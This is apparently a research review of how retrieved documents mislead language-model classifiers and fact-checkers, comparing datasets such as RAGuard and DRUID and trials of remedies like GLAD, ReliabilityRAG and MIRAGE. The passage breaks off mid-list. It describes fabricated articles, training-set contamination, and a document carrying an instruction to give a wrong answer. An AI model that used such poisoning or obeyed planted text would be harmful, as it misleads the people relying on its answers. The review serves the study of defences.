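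However, false assurances were still somewhat harder to refute than false alarms. Each function could have several false claims, and DeepSeek-chat refuted all the false alarms for 48 of 57 repaired functions but all the false assurances for only 36 of 57 vulnerable ones. It also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, so part of its success with false alarms came from a tendency to reject warnings whether or not they were true.

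The effect also varied between samples. Qwen-plus lost almost nothing to false assurances on the first set of functions but 11 points on a later one, while DeepSeek-chat's loss fell from 11 points to 6. Over the combined sets, both lost about 8 points. Liu and Gao also turned off the built-in reasoning mode of the seven new models, though the prompt still told them to reason step by step. The average could differ with that mode on.

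A classifier that reads retrieved pages may have the same weakness when one label means nothing is wrong. It could give less scrutiny to a page stating that a product is safe or a transaction is legitimate than to one reporting a problem. None of these studies tested this with web pages, and most web pages can't be checked against the input the way a note about code can.

### When the document should change the label

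These experiments arguably penalise models for using retrieval as intended. Systems retrieve documents because a model's memory may be wrong or out of date, so a model that never changed its answer would gain nothing from them. In Sobhani and colleagues' tests on customs rules, source documents corrected far more answers than they made wrong.

The experiments also include only cases where following the document is a mistake. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right 80% of the time without documents, and its documents are right 90% of the time, independently of the classifier. In 1,000 cases, the two would disagree 260 times, with the classifier right in 80 and the document right in 180. Always following the document would correct 180 errors and introduce 80, raising accuracy from 80% to 90%. An experiment that inserts a false document into cases the classifier had right tests only cases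 like those 80, so this policy would have a harmful flip rate of 100%.

A fair test therefore also needs cases where the classifier is wrong and the document is right, so Wu and colleagues included both kinds. Harmful flip rates from one-sided tests can still show how a bad document would affect predictions if the retriever returned it, but not whether the classifier relies too much on documents overall.

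The right response also depends on the task:

| Situation | Appropriate response |
|---|---|
| The instructions are to answer only from the document | Follow the document |
| The fact may have changed and the document is newer | Usually follow the document |
| The input itself disproves the document | Keep the label |
| Stronger independent evidence supports the label | Keep the label |
| Two documents disagree and neither is clearly better | Report the conflict or abstain |

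In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models told to use only a contradictory document gave its answer 95% to 99% of the time. Changing an answer to match the document is correct under that instruction, even if the new answer is false. Most retrieval prompts are less explicit. The standard prompt in ClashEval told models to use the retrieved text to answer the question, which could reasonably mean that they should trust it. Telling GPT-4 to also use its own judgement made it follow the document less often.

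Researchers can call a flip an error only if they establish the correct label independently of the inserted document. The correct labels came from medical evidence in the health study and from the programmers' fixes in the code audits. Xie and colleagues measured whether models kept their initial answers, including wrong ones, so their figures measure a passage's influence rather than how often it caused an error.

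Forecasts are a harder case because the correct answer doesn't exist yet. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) added a fabricated news article to the context of five current models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The fabricated article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had favored the opposite outcome. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts about a third as often, although it may not have supported one side as clearly. On the test's yes-or-no questions, a simple system that searches once reversed 51% of such forecasts on sports, 83% on economic releases and 88% on politics.

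The models could not reliably distinguish fabricated articles from genuine news. When asked whether an article was fabricated, they flagged the fabricated ones but also nearly half of the genuine ones. Rejecting every flagged article would therefore have removed much of the evidence they needed.

Average accuracy barely changed because the researchers had set the direction of each article without regard to the outcome, so the flips that made forecasts right roughly offset those that made them wrong. But all the flips were based on events that never happened, so a user could not rely on the resulting forecasts even when they turned out to be right. Studies of forecasts should report how often labels move towards the document as well as how often they are correct.

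When documents contradict each other, "conflicting evidence" may be the best label, but the study must then offer it and count it as correct. FaithEval does this for 1,500 of its questions, according to *Thomson* (2026). A model must point out the conflict and gets no credit for choosing one answer. Park and Lee also told models to report conflicts. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini did so for only 11.5% of the questions with a contradictory passage, and Mistral, the best model, did so for 36%.

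## Tests with misleading documents found on the web

The fabricated articles in the forecasting test were written only to change the forecast. People write most web pages for other reasons, such as to complain about a politician or report the day's news. These pages seldom state the exact opposite of a query, and more often mislead a classifier through framing, omission or an old date.

Take an invented claim, "Senator Hill voted against the 2021 veterans' health bill", which is true. A retriever might return three posts:

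- One calls Hill the best friend veterans ever had.
- One praises Hill for supporting a veterans' bill in 2021 but leaves out that it was a rival bill.
- One, from 2018, states that Hill has never voted against a veterans' bill, which was correct at the time.

None of the posts contains a false statement of fact, but each could move a classifier towards "false".

Misleading pages found on the web are harder to study than planted ones. A researcher who writes a contradictory page knows what it contradicts and can write a matching control, but someone first has to decide whether a page from the web is misleading. For this decision, the RAGuard dataset relies on a language model's errors, while the DRUID dataset relies on human annotators.

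### RAGuard: political claims and Reddit posts

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) paired 2,648 political claims with 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions. The task is to decide whether each claim is true or false, and the correct labels come from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The researchers sorted the documents into supporting, misleading and unrelated. A supporting document points to the correct verdict, so a supporting document for a false claim indicates that the claim is false.

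They tested eight models, first without documents and then with a retriever's top-ranked documents. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models.

| Documents in the input | Claude 3.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 63.7% |
| Top one | 70.1% | 62.8% |
| Top five | 68.6% | 63.1% |

Claude's net loss was 4.4 points with one document and 5.9 with five. When the researchers gave Claude only misleading documents, its accuracy fell to 36.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

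With ordinary retrieval, the accuracy of o4-mini fell by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance if as few as 6% of its verdicts changed between right and wrong. Its long reasoning before each answer may have helped, since reasoning also made models more stable in the experiments with nonsense text. But accuracy can stay stable even when many verdicts change, if the changes in each direction offset each other. Claude was also still more accurate with five documents than o4-mini was with none.

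Both models are old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the kinds of error they made are more likely to persist. In one case the researchers describe, a model read a Reddit user's opinion as fact. An opinion like the one about Senator Hill can look like evidence because it takes a clear side and names the right person, even though it doesn't report anything that happened.

In another case, the dates of the claim and the document didn't match. The model may interpret both texts correctly and still make an error, because they describe different times. A retriever that matches texts by words or meaning would not detect that the document is out of date. Newer models also make date errors. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test of models that search the web, using questions set in February 2026, and lists a mistaken timeline as one of eight causes of error.

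The RAGuard paper also describes a case in which one misleading document outweighed several supporting ones, which can happen when the document's tilt is large enough. The dataset's figures on exposure give some idea of how often this occurs.

### How often a misleading document turns up

The top document was misleading for 21.3% of the claims, and at least one of the top five was misleading for 44.8%. Retrieving five documents instead of one therefore more than doubles the share of claims with a misleading document in the input.

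If each of the five documents independently had a 21.3% chance of being misleading, 70% of claims would have at least one misleading document (1 − 0.787⁵). If the five documents for a claim were always either all misleading or all harmless, the share would stay at 21.3%. The actual figure is about halfway between the two, which suggests that misleading documents cluster around certain claims. Lower-ranked documents may also be misleading less often than the top one, for instance because more of them are unrelated to the claim.

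We can combine these shares with Claude's accuracy. Suppose Claude was right on 36.0% of the claims with a misleading document, as it was when it read nothing else. With one document per claim, its accuracy on the remaining claims would have to be

(70.1 − 0.213 × 36.0) / 0.787 = 79.3%

to give the overall score of 70.1%. This is plausible, because it means that the other documents raised accuracy by about 5 points.

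With five documents, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 95% on the remaining claims, over 20 points above Claude's accuracy without documents. That is hard to believe, so Claude must have done much better than 36% on claims where a misleading document came with four others. If its accuracy on the remaining claims was again 79.3%, it was right on about 55% of the claims with a misleading document.

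The other documents therefore seem to have offered Claude some protection, as they did for GPT-4o in ClashEval. One misleading document can outweigh several supporting ones, but this was probably not the usual result for Claude. The calculation is rough because claims that attract misleading documents may be harder to judge even without those documents.

### A label that depends on GPT-4's mistakes

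The RAGuard researchers labelled a document as misleading if GPT-4 got the claim wrong when it read that document. This labelling method partly explains the low scores with misleading documents, because GPT-4 would by definition score close to zero on them, and a model that makes similar mistakes would also score badly.

The definition can also count a document as misleading when the claim is merely difficult. If GPT-4 labels a true claim false no matter what it reads, every document on that claim counts as misleading, even one that had no effect. Other models may also get that claim wrong without any documents. Claude's drop from 74.5% to 36.0% may therefore come partly from a harder set of claims. Isolating the effect of the documents would require Claude's accuracy on the same claims without documents.

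The researchers checked whether other models would assign the same labels. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if the labels always agree. Kappa was 0.789 in one comparison and 0.650 in another, so the labels don't just reflect one model's quirks. But these checks can't rule out errors that many models share, because the models learned from much of the same text.

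The results with ordinary retrieval avoid this problem because the retriever chose the documents without using the labels, and PolitiFact supplied the correct answers. Claude's losses of 4.4 and 5.9 points are therefore better evidence of harm than its score of 36.0%, even though they are far smaller.

The researchers also compared the models with people, who did better, but the study had only 64 cases and four participants. For a score near 75%, 64 cases give a margin of error of about 11 points. If the cases included documents labelled misleading because they had misled GPT-4, the comparison also favoured the participants, since nobody had picked documents that misled people.

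Finally, the researchers tried Corrective RAG, a method designed to deal with bad retrieval. It uses a separate model to grade how relevant each retrieved document is to the query, discards those with low grades and searches the web if too little is left. In the RAGuard test, accuracy still fell from 50.6% to 37.2%, probably because misleading posts are usually relevant. The post from 2018 is about Senator Hill and veterans' bills, so a relevance check would keep it.

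### DRUID: what a search engine returns for real claims

DRUID has human judgements of the evidence, so it avoids the circularity in RAGuard's labels. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built it to find out whether experiments with synthetic evidence predict how models use real search results. It has 1,329 claims from seven sources, including PolitiFact, fact-checkers in India, Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland, and a collection of claims about disputed territories. The researchers collected the evidence as follows:

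1. They searched for each claim on Google and Bing and took the top 20 results from each.
2. They cut the pages into passages of up to 200 words and used a reranking model to score each passage against the claim.
3. They chose four pages per claim and joined up to three of the best passages from each, with a limit of 300 words.
4. For most claims, they also added the summary of the original fact-check.

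This gave 5,490 pieces of evidence. Two people labelled each piece for relevance and for its stance on the claim, using only the text in front of them.

| Label | Pieces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refutes the claim | 1,760 | 32% |
| Supports the claim | 909 | 17% |
| Insufficient, leans towards refuting | 557 | 10% |
| Insufficient, leans towards supporting | 685 | 12% |
| Insufficient, contradicts itself | 410 | 7% |
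| Insufficient, neutral | 1,078 | 20% |
| Not relevant | 91 | 2% |

Half of the evidence didn't settle the claim, even though it was retrieved with two commercial search engines and a strong reranker. Only 2% was off-topic, but the annotators counted any text on the same subject as relevant. About a fifth was either off-topic or neutral, which is a better estimate of how much of the evidence had no bearing on the label.

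Contradictions were also common. For 451 of the 1,329 claims (34%), at least one piece of evidence supported the claim and another refuted it. The share ranged from 18% for claims about disputed territories to 51% for claims from the site Check Your Fact. Someone had thought these claims worth checking, so ordinary queries would probably bring up fewer contradictions than fact-checking does.

The researchers used published lists of questionable, conspiracy and satire sites to identify 3.5% of the evidence as unreliable, though the lists didn't cover the sources of about a quarter of it. Filtering by site would therefore remove little of the evidence that fails to settle a claim.

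### Real evidence compared with synthetic evidence

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. A typical claim in CounterFact is that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton works for the BBC. The evidence is the same sentence, either unchanged or with "Google" in place of "BBC". Xie and colleagues built ConflictQA by pairing a model's own answers with passages for and against them. These passages look more natural than CounterFact's, but a language model wrote many of them to argue for a particular answer.

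Real evidence is longer and less direct. A piece of evidence in DRUID averages 745 characters, compared with 570 in ConflictQA and 45 in CounterFact. Hedging words such as "may" appear in 37% of the DRUID pieces, 15% of the ConflictQA passages and almost none of the CounterFact sentences.

Real evidence also contradicts the model's own answer less often than synthetic evidence does. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge each claim without evidence and counted a conflict if the evidence supported the opposite answer. Half of the pieces of evidence in each synthetic dataset conflicted with the model's answer, because each claim comes with one piece for it and one against it. In DRUID, 653 of the 2,669 pieces with a clear stance did, or 24%.

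Conflicts in DRUID affected 58% of the supporting evidence but only 7% of the refuting evidence, because Llama called most claims false when it had no evidence. The models in the customs study similarly rejected most statements from memory. So a good part of the "conflict" with real evidence comes from a tendency to answer "false" rather than from knowledge contradicted by the evidence.

To compare how much the models used their evidence, the researchers designed a score called ACU (accumulated context usage). It works in three steps:

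1. Record the model's probabilities for "true", "false" and "none" (meaning it can't tell), with and without the evidence.
2. Express each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5, because the probability could have risen by 0.4 at most.
3. Add up the changes, counting a change as positive if it agrees with the stance of the evidence and as negative if it doesn't.

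The score runs from −3 to 3. One DRUID claim is that carbon dioxide is building up faster than at any time in the past 50,000 years. The evidence, from a fact-check, confirms this and ends with the question "So what sparked this claim?" With this evidence, Llama's probability for "true" fell from 0.67 to 0.26, while "false" rose from 0.15 to 0.35 and "none" from 0.16 to 0.37. As fractions of the largest possible change in each direction, these are −0.61, +0.24 and +0.25. All three go against the evidence, so they all count as negative and the score is about −1.1.

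Here, an accurate document that supports the correct label misled the model. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so the model may have reacted to the article's style instead of its conclusion. A planted document would be unlikely to reveal this kind of error, because its author argues clearly for one side.

The next table gives average scores for Llama and for Pythia 6.9B, an older open model.

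| Evidence | Llama: refuting | Llama: supporting | Pythia: refuting | Pythia: supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
| ConflictQA | −0.22 | 1.65 | −0.66 | 1.75 |
| DRUID | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Llama used supporting evidence three to four times as much on the synthetic datasets as on the real evidence in DRUID, and it used refuting evidence much less. On ConflictQA it moved slightly away from refuting evidence, while on DRUID it moved strongly towards it. Pythia showed the same pattern on ConflictQA, but it used supporting evidence less on CounterFact than on DRUID, so synthetic data doesn't always overstate the use of supporting evidence.

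Part of the high score for refuting evidence may be specific to DRUID. About 41% of its evidence comes from fact-checking sites, which often address the claim directly and state that it is false. Llama followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from such a site. About half of the evidence also appeared after the claim. A classifier judging a new claim that no fact-checker has written about yet would have less of this evidence and might do worse.

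The scores also depended on the prompt. Those above come from a prompt with three worked examples, which the researchers tuned on 390 pieces from DRUID. With that prompt, Llama's scores averaged over all kinds of evidence were 0.84 on DRUID, 0.74 on CounterFact and 0.71 on ConflictQA. With a prompt that had no examples, they were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.56, so DRUID went from the highest score to the lowest. Whether synthetic data overstates a model's overall use of evidence therefore depends on the prompt. The differences between supporting and refuting evidence are more informative than the overall averages.

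Llama often gave a verdict even when the evidence didn't settle the claim. With 2,045 such pieces of evidence (all except those that leaned towards supporting the claim), it answered "true" or "false" 40% of the time. Without evidence it did so 99% of the time, so the evidence did make it more cautious. Pavlíček and colleagues' claim checker was also too ready to give a verdict when its passages were merely on the right subject.

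The researchers also tested whether a document's length, readability, hedging, references to outside sources or number of words shared with the claim predicted whether a model would use it. None of these features correlated more than weakly with ACU on DRUID, although shared words did predict the use of supporting passages in ConflictQA. A filter based on any one of them probably would not catch misleading documents.

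### Newer models on the same kinds of claims

Later researchers have used both datasets, but seldom to repeat the original comparisons. The most useful new results on RAGuard come from *Preference Is Not Intervention* (Zhou, 2026). The paper uses 212 claims that had at least two supporting documents, one misleading document and one unrelated document. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Max, judged each claim without documents and then with one of the four documents at a time.

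Each model judges the same claims with and without each document, which provides the baseline that the original test with misleading documents lacked. A single document changed whether the verdict was right in 16.8% to 51.5% of cases, depending on the model, so newer models are still sensitive to single Reddit posts. These figures include corrected verdicts, and half of the documents were supporting ones, so they don't measure how often documents did harm. Zhou turned off step-by-step reasoning for twelve of the models and set it low for the other, so the same models might be more stable in normal use.

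Unrelated documents also had an effect. Zhou counted how often a document changed the correctness of both models in a pair. Divided by the number of possible cases, these counts come to about 14% for misleading documents, 10% for supporting ones and 7% for unrelated ones.

Zhou mainly asked whether a model's reactions are consistent from one claim to the next. For each pair of models, Zhou measured how often documents that affected both helped one and harmed the other. Zhou then split the claims in half and checked whether the same pairs disagreed in both halves. On RAGuard, the correlation between the halves was 0.75 for all documents and 0.71 for misleading ones. On RAMDocs, a set of questions with open answers, the correlation for misleading documents was only 0.10.

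The fixed labels may explain this difference. When Zhou let the models choose between two given answers on RAMDocs, the correlation for misleading documents rose to 0.59. This result is only suggestive, because Zhou could measure it just on questions where the correct answer came first. If the result holds, developers could learn more from one test set about a classifier's weaknesses than about those of a question-answering system.

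Zhou also measured how much a document's effect depends on the model. For each of 100 questions with open answers, Zhou gave nine models eight documents and removed one at a time. When removing a document changed the score of at least one model in a pair, it changed only one model's score in 72% of cases. When it changed both scores, they moved in opposite directions a third of the time. Labels based on GPT-4's errors may therefore describe other models less well than the kappa values suggest, especially on tasks without fixed labels.

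Newer work with DRUID leaves out much of what makes the dataset realistic. Yu and colleagues excluded the pieces with insufficient evidence because a method could fail on them without being flawed. That was reasonable for testing whether added text helps, but it removed half of what the search engines had returned. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which examines how models represent truth internally, uses only the claims about disputed territories, politics and science. Nobody seems to have repeated the ACU comparison between real and synthetic evidence with the leading models of 2026.

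A larger study suggests that the choice of collection matters a great deal. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the models scored a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 when answering from memory. These scores are not comparable with RAGuard's, because the models had to choose among PolitiFact's finer ratings, not just true and false. Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.06 on average, and live web search helped more, though unevenly.

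In RAGuard, retrieval lowered Claude's accuracy on the same type of claim. The two results can both be right, because a web search can return news reports, official records and the fact-checks themselves, while RAGuard's retriever could return only Reddit discussions. RAGuard is therefore closer to testing retrieval when good sources are missing, as they often are in the first hours after a politician makes a claim.

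## Trials of remedies

Corrective RAG lowered accuracy on RAGuard because it discards documents by relevance, and most misleading posts are relevant. Some other remedies remove suspicious documents or keep only those that agree with each other. Others change how a model learns to read documents or how it picks its output, or make models judge the same evidence several times.

All of them can also discard good evidence, so a trial needs to report what happens when nothing is wrong with the documents. For the damaged cases, a useful measure is *recovery*, the share of the lost performance that a remedy restores:

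recovery = (score with the remedy − score without it) / (clean score − score without it)

If misleading documents lower a score from 0.60 to 0.40 and the remedy raises it to 0.55, recovery is 75%.

### Filtering out suspicious evidence

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested filters on two sets of claims with evidence from noisy web reports. RAWFC has three labels (true, half true and false), and LIAR-RAW has six. The classifier was DeBERTa, a small language model that takes the claim and the retrieved sentences as input.

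For each training claim, the researchers added five sentences that argued for a wrong label. These made up only 3.1% of the training evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW, but up to 35.2% of the retrieved sentences that the classifier read, presumably because each one addressed a claim directly.

The added sentences were only in the collection the classifier retrieved from during training. It was tested with a clean collection, so the harm came through training. If a third of the evidence retrieved for a true claim contradicts it, the classifier has to learn to output "true" despite text that refutes the claim, and it may then misread accurate evidence too. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

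The table shows average F1 over five training runs with each of two embedding retrievers. GLAD is the researchers' own filter and RAGDefender is an earlier one.

| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Contaminated | With RAGDefender | With GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen2 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.236 |
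| LIAR-RAW, Qwen2 | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.239 |

In a separate set of single runs, the largest relative drop in F1 was 46.9%, on LIAR-RAW. A single run is weak evidence, but the five-run averages on LIAR-RAW showed similar drops of 48% and 50%. On RAWFC, F1 fell by only about 7%. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the finer labels in LIAR-RAW, where a small shift in a prediction is enough to change it to a neighbouring label. LIAR-RAW also had more than twice as large a share of contaminated evidence as RAWFC.

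The contaminated LIAR-RAW classifiers scored below the roughly 0.17 expected from guessing among six labels. They may have learned to treat supporting evidence as refuting a claim and vice versa, though a classifier that outputs only one or two labels can also score this low.

GLAD retrieves 20 sentences, gives each a suspicion score and passes the ten least suspicious to the classifier. The score averages two signals:

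- **Distance in meaning.** GLAD compares a sentence's embedding with those of the other 19. The less similar they are on average, the more suspicious the sentence.
- **Unusual wording.** GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by the words and word pairs they contain, and treats the largest cluster as genuine. A sentence is more suspicious if its wording is far from that cluster or if its own cluster is small.

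GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the contradictory sentences. It always discards ten sentences, half of what it retrieves, so choosing them at random would remove about 50% of the contradictory ones. Filtering by distance in meaning alone removed 57% to 78%. Filtering by unusual wording alone removed only 17% to 27%, so it mostly discarded good evidence. Yet adding unusual wording to distance in meaning improved detection, which the researchers had not expected.

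On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% of the lost F1 with one retriever and 80% with the other. The recovery figures for RAWFC, 139% and 72%, are unreliable because the loss was only about 0.04 and scores varied by 0.02 to 0.05 between training runs. Without contamination, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, sometimes increasing it, which is within the variation between runs.

RAGDefender's designers reported a detection rate of 94%, but the rate was only 27–38% in this test. They had developed the filter against passages optimised to rank highly, which tend to read oddly and stand out from real evidence. The sentences in this test were fluent and used the same vocabulary as the genuine ones. In one of the four settings, the classifier did worse with RAGDefender than with no filter.

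GLAD might suffer a similar drop against text written to evade it, which the researchers list as the most pressing thing to test. It also relies on wrong sentences being outliers. If most of the retrieved sentences repeat a false claim, GLAD would tend to remove the lone correction as the outlier. Because the contamination affected only training, the trial doesn't show whether GLAD protects a trained classifier from a misleading page retrieved during use.

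### Keeping the largest set of documents that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for contradictions between the answers that different documents lead to, so fluent wording gives a false document no advantage. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model answers the query from each document separately. If it replies "I don't know", the document drops out.
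2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. If it finds a contradiction, the system links the two documents.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no links between them. If several sets tie, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model answers the query again using only that set.

Suppose a retriever returns five pages about when Sydney's Harbour Bridge opened. Pages 1, 2 and 3 lead to the answer 1932, page 4 to 1930 and page 5 to 1931. The second model marks page 4 as contradicting all the others. It also marks page 5 as contradicting page 3, but misses the contradictions between page 5 and pages 1 and 2. Two sets of three pages therefore contain no marked contradictions, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system chooses {1, 2, 3} because page 3 ranks above page 5, so the missed contradictions do no harm. If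 page 5 had ranked above page 3, the system would have chosen {1, 2, 5}, which includes a page with the wrong date.

Shen and colleagues prove that the system keeps exactly the good documents under three conditions: the good documents are a majority, they don't contradict each other, and the second model finds every contradiction between a good document and a bad one. The good documents then form a set with no links between them that contains more than half of all the documents. Any such set that includes a bad document must leave out every good one, so it is smaller.

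A weaker result also holds for a second model that makes mistakes. If at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a bad document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The condition on error rates is strict, since with eight good documents the second model must report a false contradiction for no more than about 6% of the pairs. The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, although one badly phrased answer could easily cause several errors.

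Simulations of small cases were more encouraging. In these, the system found false contradictions in 5% of document pairs and missed 20% or 40% of the real ones. It almost never kept a bad document unless more than about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were bad.

A system that keeps the largest consistent set of documents will keep the bad ones and discard the good ones when the bad ones are in the majority and agree with each other. This can happen even when every document is accurate. If a user searches for "Harbour Bridge" meaning Sydney's, and the retriever returns four accurate pages about Auckland's bridge and one about Sydney's, the system keeps the Auckland pages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous queries may have no single consistent majority, and suggest that a future version could report several answers or ask the user what they meant.

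With fixed labels, if two documents contradict each other whenever they lead to different labels, the largest consistent set is the documents behind the most common label. Each document therefore gets one vote, so three casual mentions can outvote an official correction. Broder and colleagues' system counts votes the same way, but this method uses rank to break ties.

The main trials used question answering. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it was given ten documents. In some tests, the researchers replaced one of the ten with a false passage.

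| | RealtimeQA, all documents | RealtimeQA, largest set | Natural Questions, all documents | Natural Questions, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false document | 77% | 76% | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| False document ranked first | 45% | 70% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| False document ranked tenth | 55% | 76% | 63.6% | 65.8% |

Performance on clean cases fell by at most one point, which could be due to chance, since RealtimeQA had only 100 questions. The system recovered less when the false document ranked first, because ties are then resolved in favour of that document.

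A multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA is closer to classification. In this test, one of the ten documents contained an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. When that document came last, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 19% with all ten documents and 68% with the largest consistent set. When it came first, accuracy was 51% with all ten and 65% with the largest consistent set.

Answering from each document separately makes queries slower. The median time per query for Mistral 7B rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, of which the separate answers took 0.27 seconds, more than any other step. Finding the largest set took under a thousandth of a second.

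### Ignoring the documents when they conflict too much

When most of the retrieved passages are misleading, one remedy is to answer the query without them. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) split the passages into sentences and link those that support or contradict each other. Their system drops sentences that fit badly with the rest. If too many of the remaining links are contradictions, or the sentences come from too few websites, the system discards all the retrieved text and the model answers using only what it learned in training.

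They tested this on long answers, scored by how many of the statements in them were factually supported. The figures are averages for GPT-4o-mini:

| | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the passages altered | 75.9 | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All of the passages altered | 75.9 | 39.9 | 78.0 |

When half the passages were good, MIRAGE scored higher than the model did without documents, so it must have kept useful evidence. When every passage was bad, it scored only slightly higher than the model did without documents. Eletter and colleagues note that most of the gain in that case came from ignoring the passages.

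The system can detect a majority of false passages only if they contradict each other. In this trial, a language model altered each passage separately, so the errors probably seldom matched. A rumour that many sites have copied would look consistent. Falling back on the model's memory also helps least with the queries that most need retrieval, such as "ua 1234", about which a model without documents has almost no information.

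### Training the reader to recognise false documents

An older approach trains the model that reads the documents to detect altered ones. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a model that encodes each document separately, then combines the encodings to produce an answer. They added a *discriminator*, a single network layer that predicts from a document's encoding whether someone has altered the document. They trained the discriminator and the question-answering model together so that the encodings would carry signs of alteration.

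In most of their tests, altered documents had the right answer replaced by another name of the same type. These are the shares of Natural Questions test questions that the model answered correctly from five documents:

| Altered documents | Without discriminator | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| 15% | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| 35% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

The discriminator barely reduced performance on clean documents, but it recovered at most about a quarter of the performance lost to altered ones. With 25% of the documents altered, 96% of those it flagged had been altered, but it missed over a third of the altered ones. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to find the altered documents, only 32% of those it flagged had been altered. Giving GPT-3.5 the discriminator's results helped, but with 35% of the documents altered it still scored lower than with no documents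 (28.6% compared with 36.8%).

A discriminator of this kind learns to recognize alterations rather than falsehoods, and an accurate page about the wrong subject contains no alterations. In a sample the researchers checked, 27.5% of the name swaps clashed with the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to detect. On documents that GPT-4 had rewritten more naturally, the average gain on Natural Questions fell to 1.3 points. Hong and colleagues found that the model needed training on both kinds of alteration to handle both.

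### Weighing the documents against memory

*Intent-guided decoding* leaves the model's training alone and changes how it chooses each word of its answer. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, run the same model on three kinds of prompt: the normal one with the question and documents, one that tells it to follow the most relevant snippet, and one without documents. They combine the three probabilities of each possible next token v:

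final p(v) ∝ normal p(v) × (snippet p(v) / memory p(v))^λ

The method first checks whether the model has a stable answer from memory that it scores well above the document's answer. If so, it outputs the answer from memory directly. Otherwise, it uses λ to adjust the answer, with positive values moving it towards the document and negative values towards memory. λ stays near zero while the document and memory predict similar tokens. When they differ, its sign depends on whether the user asked the model to follow the text or find the truth, and on whether the document or memory gives the more confident prediction.

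With two labels, the formula becomes a sum of margins:

final margin = normal margin + λ × (snippet margin − memory margin)

Suppose a claim checker's memory gives a margin of 2.2 in favour of "supported", a snippet from a false page gives −1.8, and the normal prompt gives −0.4, so the checker would answer "refuted". With λ = −0.3, the final margin is −0.4 − 0.3 × (−1.8 − 2.2) = 0.8, and the label returns to "supported". In terms of Kawada and Kellis's rule, the method restores some of the weight that the model's prior had lost. The method would make the same change if the page were right and the memory out of date.

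The trials used five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and six sets of short-answer questions. On three sets the documents were misleading, and the prompt told the models to give the true answer even if the documents contradicted it. This instruction alone did little. Qwen2.5 14B answered 92.8% of one set correctly from memory but only 36.0% with the misleading documents. Intent-guided decoding raised its accuracy to 89.4%. Across all models and misleading sets, the method raised accuracy by 13.0 to 65.4 percentage points.

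On the three datasets with correct documents, the method lowered accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 to 7.2 points. Qwen3 32B lost 2.4 points on average with correct documents and gained 48.4 with misleading ones, so the method would raise its overall accuracy if more than about 5% of queries came with misleading documents. For Llama 3 8B, the threshold would be about 14%.

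These thresholds are probably too low for ordinary use, because the misleading sets consist largely of facts the models knew, and the method can only recover an answer the model has memorized. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test designed to prevent models from answering from memory. It uses invented private facts, with documents that include both the correct answer and plausible contradictions, so a model has to retrieve the documents and then choose between them on their merits.

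Jin and colleagues also tested their method when the user instructed the model to follow the documents. The models then gave the document's answer at least as often as before on all the misleading sets, which wouldn't have happened if the method simply distrusted documents. The method's main practical drawback is that it needs several runs of the model and access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

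### Larger models, votes and divided roles

A system can also use more computation to judge the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues compared three ways of doing this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 real claims from AVeriTeC. Each claim came with at least eight passages, some containing the annotators' evidence and the rest written for other claims on similar topics. Every system received the same passages and none could search, so differences in the results came from judging, not retrieval.

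The baseline was a single verdict from Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The alternatives were:

- **A larger model.** The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 gives one verdict.
- **A vote.** The 9B model judges each claim five times with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority decides.
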